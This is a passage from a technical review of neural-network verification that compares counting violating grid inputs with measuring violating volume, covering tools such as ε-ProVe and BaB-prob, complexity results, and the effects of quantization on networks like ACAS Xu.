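The setting ε = 0.8 means that the estimate should lie between 20% and 180% of the true volume with a probability of at least 80%. On the 142 formulas with a known exact volume, the errors were much smaller, with a median of 5.9% and a maximum of 39%. When ε was reduced to 0.1, ttc solved only two fewer formulas. The guarantee holds for the algorithm but not for the program, which uses faster sampling and volume routines because the proven ones would need an impractical number of steps.

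Shaw and colleagues generated all 1,131 formulas from cubes, simplices and zonotopes (shapes built by adding line segments), with 6 to 34 dimensions and 6 to 42 polytopes per formula. None comes from a neural network. They left out a standard library of formulas because some of its regions are so thin, about 10⁻⁷ in one direction, that the other two tools wrongly treat them as having no volume. Finding the polytopes never took more than 1.2 seconds, and on the slower formulas most of the time went into computing volumes. For a network with millions of patterns and five inputs, finding the polytopes would take most of the time instead, so the results are weak evidence of how ttc would perform on it.

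Equality constraints are another difficulty because, as Shaw and colleagues note, they reduce the volume to zero. Verifiers usually use equations to describe a network's hidden values. If a formula contains an input x between 0 and 1 and a hidden value h = ReLU(x − ½), its solutions form a bent line in the plane of x and h. That line has no area, even though every x between 0 and 1 is allowed.

Shaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to lower-dimensional volumes, but this would not directly give the right answer either. The bent line is about 1.21 units long, while the interval of inputs has length 1. Computing the volume of the inputs requires eliminating the hidden values first, for example by fixing activation patterns.

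A related technique, weighted model integration, integrates a density over the solutions of a formula that can mix real numbers with true-or-false variables. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) applies it to machine-learning models. With a constant density, the technique computes a volume. It also needs computation both to find the pieces and to integrate over each one.

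### Why splitting boxes never ends

Splitting boxes avoids both activation patterns and complicated polytopes, because the volume of a box is the product of its side lengths. But over the real numbers, boxes can be split forever, and a slanted boundary always passes through some of them.

The corner network, whose violating inputs lie below the line x₁ + x₂ = ½, shows the problem. After m rounds of halving in both directions, the boxes have side length 2⁻ᵐ. The line runs through the inside of 2ᵐ⁻¹ boxes, each of area 2⁻²ᵐ, so the undecided boxes have a total area of 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾. (Boxes that only touch the line at a corner do not affect the area.) The boxes wholly below the line give a lower bound on the violating area, and adding the undecided boxes gives an upper bound.

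| Rounds | Undecided boxes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 5 | 16 | 11.72% | 13.28% |
| 10 | 512 | 12.476% | 12.524% |
| 20 | 524,288 | 12.49998% | 12.50002% |

The bounds close in on the true value of 12.5% but never meet. Each round halves the gap between them and doubles the number of undecided boxes. With five inputs and a flat slanted boundary, halving the gap would multiply the number of undecided boxes by about 16.

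Splitting does end if the boundary is parallel to the axes and lies on a cut, such as x₁ = ½. If the boundary is moved to x₁ = ⅓, the halving never ends. Trained weights will almost never produce a boundary that lies along the cuts. The violating shares quoted earlier for three ACAS Xu networks come from adding up the volumes of boxes, so they can be exact only up to the box size at which the tool stopped splitting.

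### The stopping size in ε-ProVe

Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that splitting could continue indefinitely, and their tool for listing safe regions, ε-ProVe, stops splitting a box when its sides reach length ε. It leaves any undecided box out of the safe region, which can only make the reported region smaller. The result again depends on a resolution the user chooses, even though the inputs are real numbers.

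ε-ProVe decides whether a box is safe by running the network on a few thousand random points in it. This gives only a statistical guarantee that, with high confidence, at most a small chosen share of each accepted box is unsafe.

A second guarantee concerns how much of the safe region the tool finds. Suppose that boxes with sides of at least kε can fill the region exactly. Their edges need not line up with the tool's grid of step ε, so each box may lose up to one grid step at either end of each side. At least (k − 2)/k of every side remains, and in d dimensions the tool finds at least

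((k − 2)/k)ᵈ

of the safe volume. For k = 10, this is 64% with two inputs but only 33% with five. Guaranteeing 95% with five inputs requires k = 196, so every side of every box must be at least 196 grid steps long.

Marzari and colleagues describe this assumption as requiring that the safe region not be "too scattered", but it is stricter than that for a region with a slanted edge. Boxes of a fixed minimum size cannot fill a triangle, because they always leave gaps along the slanted side. The corner network's triangle therefore violates the assumption for every k, even though it is a single compact region.

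The argument still applies to boxes placed inside the triangle. With ε = 2⁻¹⁰ and k = 10, a staircase of such boxes covers about 98% of the triangle, and multiplying by the factor of 64% gives a guaranteed share of about 63%. The grid cells of size ε that lie wholly inside the triangle actually cover 99.8% of it, so the bound is very loose.

The theorem also requires the share of each accepted box that may be unsafe to be smaller than the volume of one grid cell, with the whole input box scaled to volume 1. That share was 0.5% in the experiments. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so a cell larger than 0.5% of the input box has sides longer than 0.34, and fewer than three cells fit along an axis. Since the guarantee is above zero only when k is at least 3, the theorem guarantees no coverage for ACAS Xu at this setting.

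In practice, ε-ProVe did much better than its guarantee.

| Network | Inputs | Safe share found | Reference value | Time for ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two-input network | 2 | 78.50% | 79.1% (splitting) | 0.4 s |
| Second two-input network | 2 | 43.69% | 44.46% (splitting) | 0.3 s |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 64.72% | 67.59% (sampling) | 60.6 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1, property φ2 | 5 | 97.47% | 99.25% (sampling) | 26.9 s |

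The splitting method took more than three hours to compute each of its two reference values. These supposedly exact values differ by up to 0.3 percentage points from those in the earlier paper on counting, although the networks appear to be the same.

For ACAS Xu, ε-ProVe's result is much less accurate as a measure of violations than as a measure of the safe share. ε-ProVe did not report 2.53% of the box as safe, while the violating share estimated from a million random samples is 0.75%. An error of less than two percentage points in the safe share therefore makes the estimate of the violating share more than three times too large.

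### Splitting on units

When inputs are real numbers, splitting can end if it branches on whether units are on or off instead of dividing the inputs. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) picks a unit that can be either on or off, creates one branch for each case, and repeats. The method ends after finitely many splits because every unit in every branch is eventually fixed, which makes the network linear within each branch.

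It can often stop much earlier, because linear formulas bound the output even while some units are undecided. In the two-unit network above, both weighted sums range from −1 to 1. For any t in that range, ReLU(t) lies between t and (t + 1)/2. Substituting these bounds for both ReLU terms puts the output between −x₁ and 3/2 − 2x₁. The upper bound shows that every input with x₁ > ¾ violates the property, but the lower bound rules out violations for almost no inputs.

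| Units fixed | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25% | 100% |
| first unit | 28.1% | 66.7% |
| both units | 31.25% | 31.25% |

Once both units are fixed, the bounds meet at the exact value. Splitting boxes would never reach that value for this network because its boundary has slanted parts.

Wang and Tsiotras check whether the probability of a desired output reaches a given threshold, so their method stops as soon as the bounds are tight enough to tell. They tested it on classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and on problems from the 2025 verification competition. It consistently outperformed earlier methods when the number of inputs was medium or high. Splitting boxes is infeasible for a full image, since halving each of the 784 inputs of an MNIST classifier just once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

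However, the program must still find the probability that a random input satisfies each branch's linear inequalities. For inputs drawn uniformly from a box, this probability is the volume of a polytope divided by the volume of the box. Wang and Tsiotras note that the calculation is easier for normally distributed inputs and other distributions require integration or random sampling. If the program uses sampling, the final bounds agree only to within the sampling error, even when every unit is fixed.

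### Covering most of the region

Many recent methods aim to cover most of the violating region instead of measuring all of it. They compute a preimage, the set of permitted inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. When those outputs are the forbidden ones, the preimage is the violating region.

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) uses linear bounds like those above to find a polytope wholly inside the preimage. It then adjusts the bounds to enlarge the polytope, splits the input region and repeats this on each part. In the two-unit network, the condition x₁ > ¾ defines such a polytope, which already covers four fifths of the violating region. Zhang and colleagues, whose PREMAP builds on this work, show that the polytope is the exact preimage on parts of the input region where the same inputs qualify under the linear bound as under the network.

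These methods need a test for when they have covered enough. Marzari and colleagues (2025) define coverage as the volume found divided by the preimage's total volume. Computing that total exactly takes too much computation, so programs usually estimate it from random samples. This works well for large regions but can fail for very small ones, such as the violating share of 0.00012% that a million samples missed. The estimated volume would then be zero, and the coverage would be undefined.

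Marzari and colleagues argue that methods whose polytopes provably contain no wrong inputs still scale poorly. Their method, RF-ProVe, trains decision trees on sampled inputs, turns the trees' branches into boxes and tests each box with fresh samples. The boxes may contain a small share of wrong inputs. Trees of depth D give a precision of 2⁻ᴰ, and the method leaves out regions it cannot resolve at that precision, much as ε-ProVe leaves out undecided boxes.

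*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) also treats exact preimages as infeasible in general. It trains networks that certify the safety of a controlled system, and during training it searches for inputs where a certificate fails. In a small example, it aims to cover 95% of the unsafe region, which is enough to show where the network needs more training without computing the exact volume.

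## Is counting grid points harder than measuring volume?

Exact counting and exact volume computation both become infeasible as networks grow. Complexity theory can show whether better tools could change that, at least in the worst case. The two problems are about equally hard to solve exactly. Approximating the volume is sometimes much easier than approximating the count, depending on the kind of error one accepts and the shape of the violating region.

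### What #P-completeness means

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. #P is the counting version of NP. Under the definition Chistikov and colleagues use, a #P function counts the solutions for an input. Each solution must have polynomial length, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and a program must be able to check it in polynomial time. The number of violating grid points fits this definition, because a grid point is a short string of digits and running the network shows whether it violates the property.

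A problem in #P is #P-complete if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in #P. Such a method would also solve every problem in NP, since anyone who can count a problem's solutions can tell whether it has any. Stargalla and colleagues write that researchers commonly believe no such method exists.

### Turning a formula into a network

Marzari and colleagues prove that #DNN-Verification is #P-complete with a construction from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which had applied it to the question of whether any violation exists. The construction starts from a 3-SAT formula, a list of clauses with three literals each. A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" holds if at least one of its literals is true, and the formula holds if all its clauses do.

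The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It consists of three kinds of small building blocks, called gadgets:

- The negation gadget computes 1 − x.
- The clause gadget computes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) from the values of the three literals. The result is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 otherwise. Without the ReLU, a clause with two true literals would score 2.
- The conjunction gadget adds up the scores of all the clauses.

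If the formula has n clauses, the network outputs n exactly when all of them are satisfied. If an output of n counts as a violation, the violating inputs are the formula's satisfying assignments. Counting violations therefore means counting satisfying assignments, which is a classic #P-complete problem.

This match depends on the inputs taking only the values 0 and 1, which Marzari and colleagues assume "for simplicity". They add that one can relax this assumption to a range of values by discretizing, and conclude that any input with output n must consist of zeros and ones. For this network, that conclusion is wrong once other values are allowed.

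### Eight clauses that cannot all hold

Three variables give eight clauses that contain each variable once, plain or negated. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false. For example, setting all three variables to false makes "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" false. On inputs of 0 and 1, the network's output is therefore always 7 rather than 8, and the violation count is 0 of 8 inputs.

If the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, all three can be ½, which is the centre of the cube. Every literal is then ½ too. The literals of each clause add up to 3/2, so each clause scores 1 and the output is 8. The centre therefore violates the property, even though the formula has no solution.

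In general, a clause scores 1 if its literals add up to at least 1. Of the eight clauses, the hardest to meet at a given point is the one whose literals are the smaller of xⱼ and 1 − xⱼ for each variable. That smaller value is ½ − |xⱼ − ½|, so all eight clauses score 1 exactly when

|x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| + |x₃ − ½| ≤ ½.

This region is an octahedron whose corners are the centres of the cube's six faces. It consists of two pyramids, each with a base of area ½ and a height of ½, so its volume is 1/6.

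| Permitted inputs | Violating inputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only 0 and 1 | 0 of 8 | 0% |
| Grid with step ½ | 7 of 27 | 25.9% |
| Grid with step 0.1 | 231 of 1,331 | 17.4% |
| Grid with step 0.01 | 171,801 of 1,030,301 | 16.7% |
| All real numbers from 0 to 1 | infinitely many | 16.7% by volume |

Only the first row reflects how many solutions the formula has. On a grid with step ½, the centre violates the property for every 3-SAT formula, so even deciding whether a violation exists becomes trivial.

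### Forcing the inputs to be 0 or 1

Katz and colleagues saw that real inputs were a problem. They added a gadget to each input that was meant to confine it to values within a small distance ε of 0 or 1. The gadget computes

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε),

and the property requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. But if x is anywhere between ε and 1 − ε, both terms are 0, which is an allowed result. The gadget therefore excludes nothing, and the centre of the cube still counts as a violation.

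Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed this error and proposed a different gadget:

z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½.

It equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring z = 0 for every input leaves only the corners of the cube. They mention that Katz and colleagues also repaired the gadget, slightly differently, in a later version of their paper.

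Sälzer and Lange then fit the construction into a network with one hidden layer and one output. For k inputs between 0 and 1, the network computes the sum of |xⱼ − ½| over all inputs, minus the sum of ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) over all clauses. The first sum reaches its maximum of k/2 only at the corners, and the second is 0 only if every clause holds. The output therefore equals k/2 at exactly those inputs that encode satisfying assignments. For the eight clauses, the output is ½ at every corner, so it never reaches 3/2.

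This also repairs the proof of Marzari and colleagues. If an output of k/2 counts as a violation, every grid that contains 0 and 1 has exactly as many violating inputs as the formula has satisfying assignments, and the same holds over the real numbers. Counting violations is therefore #P-complete on all such grids, including fine ones. But every violating input is an isolated point, so the violating volume is 0 however many satisfying assignments there are. The repaired proof therefore implies nothing about how hard it is to measure volume.

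Sälzer and Lange found a second gap in the argument that the yes-or-no problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues propose the violating input as the short proof of a violation, but a real number can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU unit. A linear program can check in polynomial time whether some violating input has that pattern. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also supplies the missing limit on the length of the input.

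Either kind of proof is enough for a yes-or-no answer, but the choice matters for counting, because counting violating patterns is different from counting violating inputs. The two-unit network in the discussion of exact volumes has three violating patterns and a volume fraction of 31.25%, and neither number determines the other.

### Exact volume is just as hard

Dyer and Frieze (1988), in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, proved that computing a polytope's volume is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, another standard #P-complete problem. The result carries over to neural networks because a single hidden layer can represent any polytope. For a polytope defined by the inequalities aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, the network sums ReLU(aᵢ·x − bᵢ) over all i. Each term is 0 if x satisfies its inequality and positive otherwise, so the output is at most 0 exactly when x is in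 the polytope. A tool that computed violating volumes exactly for such networks could therefore compute the volume of any polytope.

One ReLU unit is already enough. Lawrence (1989), in *Polytope Volume Computation*, notes that Dyer and Frieze's hardness result covers a cube cut by a single flat surface. A network with the output ReLU(a·x) − t and positive weights a produces exactly this shape if outputs of at most 0 are forbidden. The corner network is the case with two inputs, weights of 1 and t = ½. Finding a violation is trivial here, since the all-zero input gives the lowest output. For k inputs between 0 and 1, Lawrence gives the violating volume as

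1 / (k! · a₁ · … · aₖ) × Σ (−1)^|v| · max(0, t − a·v)ᵏ,

where the sum runs over all 2ᵏ corners v of the cube and |v| is the number of ones in v. For the corner network, only the corner (0, 0) contributes, and the result is (½)² / 2 = ⅛. With 50 inputs, the sum has about 10¹⁵ terms.

The formula also shows why a fast method for computing volumes would give a fast method for counting. If the weights are whole numbers, the same corners contribute for all t between two neighbouring whole numbers. The volume is then a polynomial in t on that interval, and the volumes at k + 1 such values of t are enough to find its coefficients. Apart from a known factor, the leading coefficient is the number of contributing corners with an even number of ones, minus the number with an odd number of ones. With two inputs and weights of 1, this difference is 1 for t between 0 and 1, where only (0, 0) contributes,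 and −1 for t between 1 and 2, where (1, 0) and (0, 1) also contribute.

To get a plain count, one adds the same large number to every weight. The corners then enter in groups, in order of how many ones they contain. Setting t within each group in turn gives the number of its corners that satisfy the original inequality a·v ≤ t. Adding these numbers gives the total number of points below the threshold on the grid of zeros and ones. Computing this total, known as counting knapsack solutions, is #P-complete.

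Sälzer and Lange show that deciding whether a violation exists takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit. But exact counting and exact volume computation remain hard even with a single unit, as the number of inputs grows.

### Volumes too long to write down

Strictly speaking, computing an exact volume isn't a #P problem, because the value of a #P function is a whole number of polynomial length and a volume is usually a fraction. This would be a minor technicality if multiplying the volume by a short common denominator always gave a whole number. Dyer and Frieze left open whether such a denominator always exists, and Lawrence proved that it doesn't always.

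Lawrence's example in k dimensions has only 2k inequalities. For each i from 1 to k, they are

yᵢ ≥ 0 and yᵢ + (y₁/2 + y₂/4 + … + yₖ/2ᵏ) ≤ 1.

Apart from a simple factor, the volume is a sum of fractions 1/N with varying signs, where N runs from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. In two dimensions, it is

16 × (1/4 − 1/5 − 1/6 + 1/7) = 44/105.

A prime in the range of N divides only one of these denominators, so no other term can cancel it and it must divide the denominator of the result. Here the primes are 5 and 7, and both divide 105. In 20 dimensions, the range contains 73,586 primes, so the denominator of the volume has more than 440,000 digits, even though the 40 inequalities fit on a few pages.

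The entry *Volume* in an online list of polytope problems describes the exact problem as both "#P-hard" and "#P-easy". "#P-easy" means that a polynomial-time program could solve it if given answers to a #P-complete problem. After Lawrence's result, this can be true only for volumes to a stated number of digits, because exact volumes can be too long for a polynomial-time program to print. Grid counts are never that long. With k inputs and 1,001 values for each, the count has at most about 3k digits.

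This difference between the two problems hardly matters in applications, since nobody needs to know the violating share to 440,000 digits. Even in theory, the difference arises only when there are many inputs. In five dimensions, for example, Lawrence's construction involves only seven primes.

### Approximation with additive error

Random sampling estimates the violation rate and the volume fraction equally well. One draws points at random from the grid or the box, runs the network on each and takes the share of violations. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the estimate is within γ of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of draws is at least

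ln(2/δ) / (2γ²).

Estimating the violation rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence takes 26,492 draws. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network, the number of inputs or the grid step.

Chistikov and colleagues nevertheless report that approximating a volume with additive error is #P-complete. This is because γ is part of the problem's input, written in digits. A γ of 2⁻⁶⁰ can be written in a few characters, but sampling to that precision takes more than 2¹²⁰ draws.

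An estimate with an error this small also gives the exact count. If a network has 50 binary inputs, each grid point makes up 2⁻⁵⁰ of the grid. If we know the violation rate to within 2⁻⁶⁰, we can round it to the nearest multiple of 2⁻⁵⁰ and get the exact number of violations. Approximating the rate that precisely must therefore be as hard as counting.

If the running time may instead grow as a power of 1/γ, which Chistikov and colleagues describe as the usual convention, sampling can estimate both quantities in polynomial time. By the formula, estimating the smallest of the three ACAS Xu shares, 0.15%, to within a tenth of its value takes about 118 million draws, which is feasible for networks of this size.

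### Approximation with multiplicative error

An estimate is within multiplicative error ε if it lies between C / (1 + ε) and (1 + ε) · C, where C is the true answer. Chistikov and colleagues prove two theorems about approximation using a satisfiability solver. Theorem 1 covers formulas about whole numbers in bounded ranges. It gives a randomized algorithm that approximates the number of solutions with multiplicative error and runs in polynomial time if each call to the solver counts as one step. Theorem 2 covers linear formulas about real numbers, but it guarantees only an additive error for the volume.

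Theorem 1 applies to a network on a grid if the weights are fractions, because multiplying all the values by common denominators turns them into whole numbers. The algorithm then adds random parity conditions to the formula. Each condition fixes whether the sum of a random set of the input's bits is even or odd, which removes about half of the solutions. After m conditions, roughly one solution in 2ᵐ is left. The solver only has to report whether any solutions remain, and the value of m at which none do gives an estimate of the count.

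For example, VerQ2 found 374 violations among about 3 billion inputs. About eight or nine parity conditions would rule out all the violations, since 2⁸ is 256 and 2⁹ is 512. The algorithm repeats each test with new random conditions and takes a majority vote.

The algorithm sharpens this rough estimate by joining q independent copies of the formula into one. The number of joint solutions is the original count to the power of q, so taking the q-th root of the estimate also shrinks the error factor. By the formula of Chistikov and colleagues, ε = 0.1 requires 23 copies if the solver looks for one solution per call, or 9 if it looks for 20. A single query about an ACAS Xu network with 300 units would then contain between 2,700 and 6,900 units, linked by the parity conditions. The theorem counts such a query as one step, but a real solver might never finish it.

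Sampling avoids these queries, but estimating the violating share p to within a multiplicative factor takes on the order of 1/p samples. Chistikov and colleagues therefore call the two approaches complementary, with parity conditions better when p is close to zero and sampling better otherwise.

For networks in general, one can't avoid hard queries altogether. A multiplicative estimate is 0 exactly when the true value is 0, so it also answers the yes-or-no question. For grid counts, that question is NP-hard by the construction of Sälzer and Lange. The same construction doesn't work for volume, because its violating volume is always 0, but a small change gives every solution some volume. For a formula with m clauses, let a network compute

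T = m · Σ min(xⱼ, 1 − xⱼ) + Σ ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

where the first sum runs over the inputs and the second over the clauses. One hidden layer is enough, because min(x, 1 − x) equals ½ − ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(½ − x). Outputs of at most ½ count as violations.

At a corner that satisfies the formula, both sums are 0. The output is continuous, so it stays below ½ in a small region of positive volume around that corner. If the formula has no solution, the second sum is at least 1 at every corner. Moving a total distance of s away from the nearest corner lowers the second sum by at most m · s and raises the first term by exactly m · s, so the output is at least 1 everywhere and the violating volume is 0.

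This network has no violations with all eight clauses. Removing the clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" makes the corner (0, 0, 0) a solution, and the violating region around it fills at least 0.004% of the cube. Deciding whether the volume is zero is therefore NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and so is approximating the volume within any multiplicative factor.

With a solver's help, measuring volume also seems no harder than counting in this respect. A region described by short fractions can't have an arbitrarily small positive volume. One could therefore choose a grid so fine that the total volume of the cells on the region's boundary is negligible even compared with the smallest possible positive volume. The cells' indices would still be short, and one could apply the method of Theorem 1 to the cells.

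### When volume is easier to approximate

Measuring volume has an advantage if the violating region is a single polytope. *A Random Polynomial Time Algorithm for Approximating the Volume of Convex Bodies* (Dyer, Frieze and Kannan, 2009), the later text of a 1991 result, gives a polynomial-time method for approximating the volume of any convex body with multiplicative error. A body is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The method needs only a test of whether a given point lies inside the body, not a satisfiability solver.

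Plain sampling from a surrounding box fails in high dimensions because the body may fill only a tiny share of the box. The remedy is to use a series of nested shapes that starts with a small ball inside the body and ends with the whole body. A random walk inside each shape produces nearly uniform samples, and the share that lands in the previous shape estimates the ratio of the two volumes. Dividing the ball's volume by the product of these ratios gives an estimate of the body's volume. Each shape is only moderately larger than the one before, so no ratio is small enough to need many samples.

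The first version was far from practical because its running time grew with about the 26th power of the dimension, according to Lovász and Vempala (2003). Their paper, *Simulated Annealing in Convex Bodies and an O∗(n4) Volume Algorithm*, reduced this to roughly the fourth power. The randomness seems essential. Lovász and Simonovits (1993) cite a proof by Bárány and Füredi that methods without randomness need exponential time even for very rough estimates if they can only query individual points of the body.

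Finding even one grid point in a polytope is NP-hard in general. A 3-SAT formula translates directly into inequalities, with q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≥ 1 for each clause and 0 ≤ xⱼ ≤ 1 for each variable, where each q is xⱼ, or 1 − xⱼ if the variable is negated. The whole-number points of this polytope are the satisfying assignments, so any multiplicative approximation of their number would solve 3-SAT. The polytope's volume, however, is easy to approximate. For the eight possible clauses on three variables, the polytope is an octahedron that fills a sixth of the cube and contains no whole-number point.

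This is the clearest case in which counting grid points is harder than measuring volume, but it requires a coarse grid. If the grid is fine enough that the violation rate is close to the volume fraction, a good estimate of the volume also gives a good estimate of the count.

Few trained networks have a convex violating region. A network with one hidden layer is guaranteed to have one if all its output weights are positive and outputs below some threshold are violations. The network for T above has both positive and negative output weights, and its violating region can consist of separate pieces around many corners.

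### When the number of inputs is fixed

Counting grid points is no longer at a disadvantage when the number of inputs is fixed, as it is for ACAS Xu, which has five. In *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Counting Integral Points in Polyhedra* (1994), Barvinok proved that, in any fixed dimension, an algorithm can count the whole-number points in a polytope exactly in polynomial time. Earlier polynomial-time algorithms worked only in up to four dimensions. Computing exact volume also takes polynomial time in fixed dimension.

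De Loera (2004), who worked with colleagues to implement the algorithm in the program LattE, attributes its success to two ideas. One is to split the cones at a polytope's corners into simpler cones, some of which are subtracted from the count. The other is to store long lists of points as short fractions. In one dimension, the sum 1 + z + z² + … + zⁿ represents the whole numbers from 0 to n, with one term per number. It equals (1 − zⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − z), which stays short even if n is a billion. As z approaches 1, the fraction approaches n + 1, the number of points.

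For a network, one has to apply these methods to each linear piece. With one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, the number of pieces grows polynomially with the number of units, so exact counting and volume computation both take polynomial time, though the polynomial can be large.

This guarantee does not hold for deep networks. A layer with two units can compute 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes on to 1. Applying this function 30 times in a row takes 60 units and one input but produces 2³⁰ linear pieces, more than a billion.

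### The yes-or-no problem with limited precision

Rounding could make verification harder, because a quantized network is no longer linear on large pieces. Alsmann and colleagues compare how hard the yes-or-no problem is with exact and rounded arithmetic, for two ways of writing the property. Linear specifications are sets of linear inequalities that must all hold. Bit-vector specifications can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs, for example to require that a number's last bit be 0.

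| Network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | not applicable |
| Already stored in limited precision | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Precision given separately, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Precision given separately, floating-point with a fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Precision given separately, any floating-point format | NP-complete | at least PSPACE-hard |

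PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, and researchers generally believe it is larger.

For a network already stored in limited precision, a violating input is a short proof of the violation, because the number format limits the input's length. Hardness follows from the same kind of gadgets as before, since any reasonable number format can exactly represent their weights, which have magnitude 0, ½ or 1.

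Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved the PSPACE-hardness result in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* and took it as evidence that quantized networks are harder to verify than idealized ones. Their proof starts from formulas in which some variables are universal, meaning that the formula must hold for both of their values. With u universal variables, the right value of another variable can depend on which of up to 2ᵘ combinations they take. The proof stores a table of these right values in the bits of a single network input, which therefore has 2ᵘ bits. The problem statement stays short because it gives the number of bits as an ordinary number. With 40 universal variables, a single input would have about a trillion bits.

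Henzinger and colleagues argue that the extra difficulty comes from the quantized network, since bit-vector formulas alone are only NP-complete. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer specification language, but their results suggest that neither explanation is complete. The problem remains NP-complete with linear specifications, even if the precision is given separately, and with bit-vector specifications if the network is already stored in its final precision. It becomes PSPACE-hard only when bit-vector specifications are combined with a separately given precision. The proof does not apply to the 8-bit or 32-bit numbers that deployed networks use.

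Two problems in the same complexity class can still differ greatly in how hard they are to solve in practice. Henzinger and colleagues point out that rounding turns each activation function into a step function whose number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits. Linear programming handles the two straight pieces of an ordinary ReLU well but is extremely inefficient on such a step function.

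## Which formulation describes the deployed system?

A deployed network receives its inputs as digital numbers, so it can receive only finitely many different inputs, which favours counting. But most of these numbers represent continuous quantities such as distances, angles or speeds, and the same network may run behind different sensors and on different chips, which favours measuring volume. Designers can settle the question in favour of counting by rounding every input to a fixed grid before it reaches the network.

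### The case for counting

A camera with 8-bit brightness values can output 100/255 or 101/255, but nothing in between. If a violating region lies entirely between such values, no image from the camera can fall inside it, so it cannot cause a failure in use, though it still adds to the volume fraction. Conversely, a single violating input on the grid can occur in use even if the violating region has no volume, as in the point network.

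Fixed-point devices are an even clearer case, because the network's own arithmetic uses the grid. Downing and colleagues give the example of a medical implant that acts without a doctor's involvement. Its strict limits on power and size favour fixed-point networks. For such a device, a count like VerQ2's 12 misclassified inputs out of 1,089 includes every input in the region that the device can misclassify.

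Alsmann and colleagues argue that no computer with limited memory can do exact real arithmetic, so the quantized setting is arguably the more interesting one in practice. Results for real numbers do not automatically carry over to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *QVIP* that quantizing a network can make it lose robustness it had over the real numbers, or gain robustness it lacked. The original network can therefore have a positive violating volume while its quantized version has no violating inputs, or the other way round.

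An exact count applies to only one implementation. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same 8-bit image classifier on several processors. Two processors that shared integer routines agreed on all 1,000 test images. Processors with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965, although the model file and its scaling factors were identical. The integer sums are exact, but the software can differ in how it scales them back and rounds them. The resulting differences cancelled out in the overall accuracy, so an accuracy test would not reveal them. In 32-bit floating point, every pair of processors that Shin compared gave identical answers. A violation count computed for an 8-bit network on a developer's workstation may therefore be wrong for the device that runs the network.

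Floating-point networks can also behave differently at different precisions. Szász and colleagues altered a handwritten-digit classifier so that its accuracy was 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another altered version did the opposite. They built these networks to defeat verifiers, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a gap. For networks like these, though, a count of violations at one precision would be useless for the other.

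### The case for volume

A count can change when engineers replace a sensor, even if the network stays the same. Suppose a network with one input between 0 and 1 violates its property strictly between 0.5001 and 0.5004. A 10-bit sensor supplies the multiples of 1/1023, none of which lies in this interval, so the count is 0. A 12-bit sensor supplies the multiples of 1/4095, two of which lie in the interval, so the count is 2. The volume fraction is 0.03% with either sensor, so engineers who measured it would have known about the violation before the upgrade.

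Volume is also convenient for comparing networks that run on different hardware, since their number formats may share no useful grid. Some data have no natural grid, as Murray notes of HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset. In one test of PREMAP, Zhang and colleagues checked whether a network for vertical collision avoidance gives the first of its nine advisories the top score on at least 90% of the input region's volume. PREMAP can add up the volumes of its polytopes because they do not overlap, and the 90% threshold does not depend on any sensor or number format.

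The volume fraction still depends on the choice of coordinates, though not on their units. Suppose a controller fails whenever an intruder is within half the maximum distance. ACAS Xu describes the intruder's position by distance and angle, and in these coordinates the violating share is 50%. On a map, the same positions fill a quarter of the disc around the aircraft, so the share is 25%.

### Rounding the inputs first

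Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, propose making the grid part of the controller. The 45 ACAS Xu networks, which total 2.4 megabytes, are a compressed form of a two-gigabyte lookup table of scores for each advisory in a finite set of situations. Jia and Rinard put a layer in front of the network to round each measurement to the nearest value in the table. If q is the rounding function and N the network, the deployed controller computes N(q(x)), so it has at most as many distinct outputs as q has values.

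The researchers' grid has 32 distances, 41 angles to the intruder, 41 headings, and 4 speeds for each of the two aircraft, for a total of 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 input states. They could not get the original training data, so they generated a similar table with open-source software and trained two networks on it. The small network has five hidden layers of 50 units each, and the large one has seven hidden layers of 100 units each.

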